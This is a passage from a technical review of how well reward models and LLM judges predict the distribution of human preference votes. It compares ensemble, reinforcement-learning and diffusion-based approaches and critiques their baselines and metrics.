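Suppose seven of ten raters prefer A and the first member votes for A. The ensemble then predicts 1, so the remaining error is −0.3. Because the order of the two responses is arbitrary, each comparison could also appear in reverse, with an error of +0.3. Fitting both versions moves the new member's prediction for A towards 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.2, so it votes for B. Weighting the first member 0.7 and the new one 0.3 would make the ensemble's prediction exactly right here. When the ensemble already predicts a comparison correctly, the target is 0.5, which favours neither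 response. The same weights apply to every comparison, so later members have to correct the errors that remain.

On held-out prompts, an ensemble needed only two to four members to beat what Halpern and colleagues call the best possible single deterministic reward model. This hypothetical model always identifies the majority's choice but can only predict 0 or 1. Its squared error is (1 − m)², where m is now the majority's share of the votes, so a vote of seven to three gives an error of 0.09. Additional members helped less, and the improvement tapered off at about six.

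The baseline sounds demanding because no real model always knows the majority's choice, but it is easy to beat on contested comparisons. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of (m − ½)², which is only 0.04 for the same vote. Over a whole dataset, the difference between the two is

average of (1 − m)² − average of (m − ½)² = ¾ − average of m

The squares cancel, so the average majority shares that Halpern and colleagues report are enough to work it out:

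| Dataset | Average majority share | Lower squared error |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | Constant 0.5, by 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | Constant 0.5, by 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 76% | Perfect majority choice, by 0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 84% | Perfect majority choice, by 0.09 |

These are averages over the full datasets, and the held-out prompts may differ a little, but the gap on MultiPref is too large for that to matter. There, two equally weighted members that always vote in opposite ways would predict 0.5 every time and easily beat the baseline without having learned anything about the responses. Beating the baseline on Reddit TL;DR is much better evidence that the ensemble has learned something.

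A single reward model can also predict a vote share between 0 and 1, such as 0.7. The first member of the ensemble learns to match the vote shares through the logistic function, and only the rule for reading the ensemble turns its output into an all-or-nothing vote. Halpern and colleagues use this rule because each member is meant to train its own language model, and they expect the ranking of responses to influence that training most. The comparison is fair for that purpose, but the relevant competitor for estimating p is one reward model trained on soft labels and read through the logistic function. The experiment doesn't establish that an ensemble predicts better than such a model.

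They also checked whether the members had all learned the same thing. Each member ranked 100 generated responses to each of 50 new prompts. The rankings differed between members, with the smallest differences on Reddit TL;DR. Members must differ to represent several points of view, but noise in training can also make them differ, especially here, where each member learns from errors that partly reflect which few people happened to vote.

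### A judge trained on simulated raters

Li and colleagues report the clearest reductions in squared error, although the votes in their main test came from a model rather than people. Their judge reads two responses and outputs the probability that one is better. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the votes by comparing the responses while playing a randomly chosen persona. The researchers compared two training sets of 50,000 votes, one with a single vote on each of 50,000 prompts and the other with ten votes on each of 5,000. The test set had 1,000 other prompts with ten votes each.

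With ten votes per prompt, the judge learned by imitation to output the vote share. With single votes, it learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − (q − y)², where q is the share the judge predicts for a response and y is 1 if the simulated rater chose that response and 0 if not. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so the judge maximizes its expected reward by outputting the true share, even though training uses only one vote per prompt. A second version used a logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

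| Squared error against ten simulated votes | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, no training | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| Token probabilities after temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Imitation of vote shares | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Imitation, with written reasoning | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Reinforcement learning, squared-error reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |

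For Gemma, the best method reduced the squared error from 0.116 to 0.076. Temperature scaling, which fits a single constant, accounts for 0.032 of that 0.040 reduction, so a developer could get most of the improvement without retraining the judge. For Qwen, the constant accounts for about two thirds of the reduction. Retraining also raised Gemma's agreement with the majority from 81% to 87%, which scaling cannot do.

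A squared error of 0.076 is still large, corresponding to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. Having only ten votes per prompt adds at most 0.025 to the squared error, so the best judge was off by at least 23 points even from the simulated population it was trained to predict.

Li and colleagues conclude that many prompts with one vote each are better training data than fewer prompts with ten. This fits the earlier argument for spreading labels over more prompts, but the experiment changed the training method along with the data. Imitation trains the judge to write the right digits, while the squared-error reward depends on how close the stated number is to the target. The method seems to matter a great deal, since on Qwen the logarithmic reward did worse than both kinds of imitation despite having ten times as many prompts. A cleaner test would use the same reward on both sets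 of votes.

On Gemma, temperature scaling had a slightly lower expected calibration error than the best trained judge (0.083 against 0.088) but a higher squared error. The calibration scores presumably use only the majority verdict, which favours overconfident predictions and could explain the disagreement. If the reported Brier scores used the same individual votes as the squared error, the difference between the Brier score and the squared error would be identical for every method on a given test set, but on Gemma it ranges from 0.018 to 0.039.

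Response order can affect any test of a language model as a judge. When Li and colleagues swapped the two responses, the two stated probabilities should have added up to 1. With Qwen's token probabilities, the sum was off by 0.34 on average, so q depended heavily on which response came first. Reinforcement learning with the squared-error reward reduced the average discrepancy to 0.10. An evaluator can also cancel the effect by asking in both orders and averaging the results. Otherwise, part of the measured distance to p will come from the order.

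Li and colleagues used human votes in a second test, on PandaLM, a set of 1,000 comparisons that three human experts had each labelled independently, but they scored only agreement with the experts' majority. The Gemma judge trained with the squared-error reward agreed with the majority in 73% of cases, compared with 66% for GPT-4, now an old model. Their F1 scores, which give rare verdicts such as ties more weight, were almost equal at 0.622 and 0.618. Since the judge states a probability and each item has three votes, Li and colleagues could also have compared the judge's probabilities with the experts' vote shares. Agreement with the majority does not show whether the judge's shares transfer from simulated raters to people.

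### Predicting the spread of ratings

Wang, He and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with observed human distributions. They drew rewards from their diffusion model for responses in HelpSteer2 and measured the distance between these rewards and the raters' 0-to-4 scores, where lower is better. One baseline predicts the overall distribution of ratings for every response, another a fixed normal distribution, and a third a single rating.

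| Attribute and prediction | Wasserstein distance | JSD | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness: overall distribution | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Helpfulness: fixed normal | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.054 |
| Helpfulness: single rating | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 |
| Correctness: diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness: overall distribution | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
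| Correctness: fixed normal | 1.024 | 0.252 | 1.052 |
| Correctness: single rating | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

For helpfulness, the diffusion model was closest to the observed distributions on all three measures. For correctness, it was closest only by Wasserstein distance. On the other two measures, a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every response did slightly better than any model that used the response.

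Two numbers in the helpfulness rows look like a copying error. The single-rating baseline has exactly the same Wasserstein distance and JSD as the fixed normal distribution, but a much larger L1 distance. For correctness, the baseline has a similar L1 distance and a JSD of 0.415, so its true JSD for helpfulness is probably around 0.4. This would not affect the diffusion model's lead.

Each observed distribution rests on only three to five ratings, which changes how the distances should be read. Imagine a response to which 5%, 15%, 50%, 25% and 5% of all raters would give the five scores. Three random raters would be at least two points apart about 41% of the time, close to the 43% that Wang, He and colleagues found for helpfulness, so the spread is realistic. The expected distances from those three ratings are:

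| Prediction | Wasserstein distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| The true distribution | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| The middle rating for everyone | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Even a perfect prediction would have an L1 distance of about 0.8, so the diffusion model's 0.907 is better than it looks. But with three raters, the Wasserstein distance hardly distinguishes a perfect prediction from one that shows no disagreement between them. It mostly measures whether the predicted distribution is centred correctly. The diffusion model has its clearest lead on this measure, but a reward model that outputs a single accurate score could do equally well.

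The baselines leave the same question open, because none of them adapts its spread to the response. The paper compares the diffusion model with several other distributional reward models, including one that predicts a mean and a variance, but only on accuracy benchmarks. The distances therefore show that the model has learned something about individual responses, but not whether its flexible shape is an advantage over a bell curve or five rating categories. Scoring the other distributional models on the same ratings, with a corrected squared error for each cumulative share, would answer both questions.

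Some of the spread in ratings also comes from how people use a scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a reward model on PRISM and fitted a line for each participant that converts the model's score r into that person's predicted rating, αr + β. A participant with a high β rates everything generously, and one with a high α exaggerates differences between responses. Because some participants rated few responses, the method pulls each person's line towards the average line, more strongly when there is less data.

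| Conversion from score to rating | Typical error on held-out ratings, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each participant | 23.7 |
| Separate lines pulled towards the average | 23.3 |

Taking into account who is rating reduced the error by 8.6% compared with fitting one line for everyone. Part of this gain remained when Raj shuffled the reward scores, so that part came from how generously each person rates in general, not from the responses. When the same person rates two responses, β cancels out of the comparison, and the preferred response stays the same as long as α is positive, so accuracy on pairs was unchanged at 68%. PRISM has only one rater per item, so this result doesn't test predicted distributions, but it suggests that a reward model tested on ratings has to predict some variation that doesn't affect which response people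 prefer.

### Experts and newer models

None of these papers compares a predicted spread with the votes of experts alone. MultiPref comes closest among the preference datasets, since half of its labels come from raters classed as experts, but Zhang and colleagues and Halpern and colleagues both pool all the labels. A reward model could match the pooled votes and still mispredict how the experts' votes split if experts and crowdworkers tend to prefer different responses.

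The models are also older. Most of the tests use language models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest reward model has 70 billion. Newer reward models are considerably more accurate. Skywork-Reward-V2, for example, averages 76.9 on the benchmarks that Wang, He and colleagues use, compared with 66.2 for their diffusion model, but they did not measure how far Skywork-Reward-V2 is from human ratings. Raj cites a 2026 benchmark on which frontier reward models predict individual users' choices with at most 75.9% accuracy. It is unclear whether higher accuracy brings q closer to p. Zhang and colleagues' results give no reason to assume that it does, since their two largest models were no better than the small ones at recognising disagreement.

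A first test on experts could use existing labels, because the two-label estimator works with MultiPref's two expert votes per comparison. All of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 comparisons could serve as test data for a public reward model that was not trained on them. If the votes are independent and the model's errors resemble those of the uneven model in the earlier example, the standard error would be about 0.003, small enough to detect a typical miss of 10 percentage points. PandaLM's three votes per comparison would allow the same calculation on a smaller scale.
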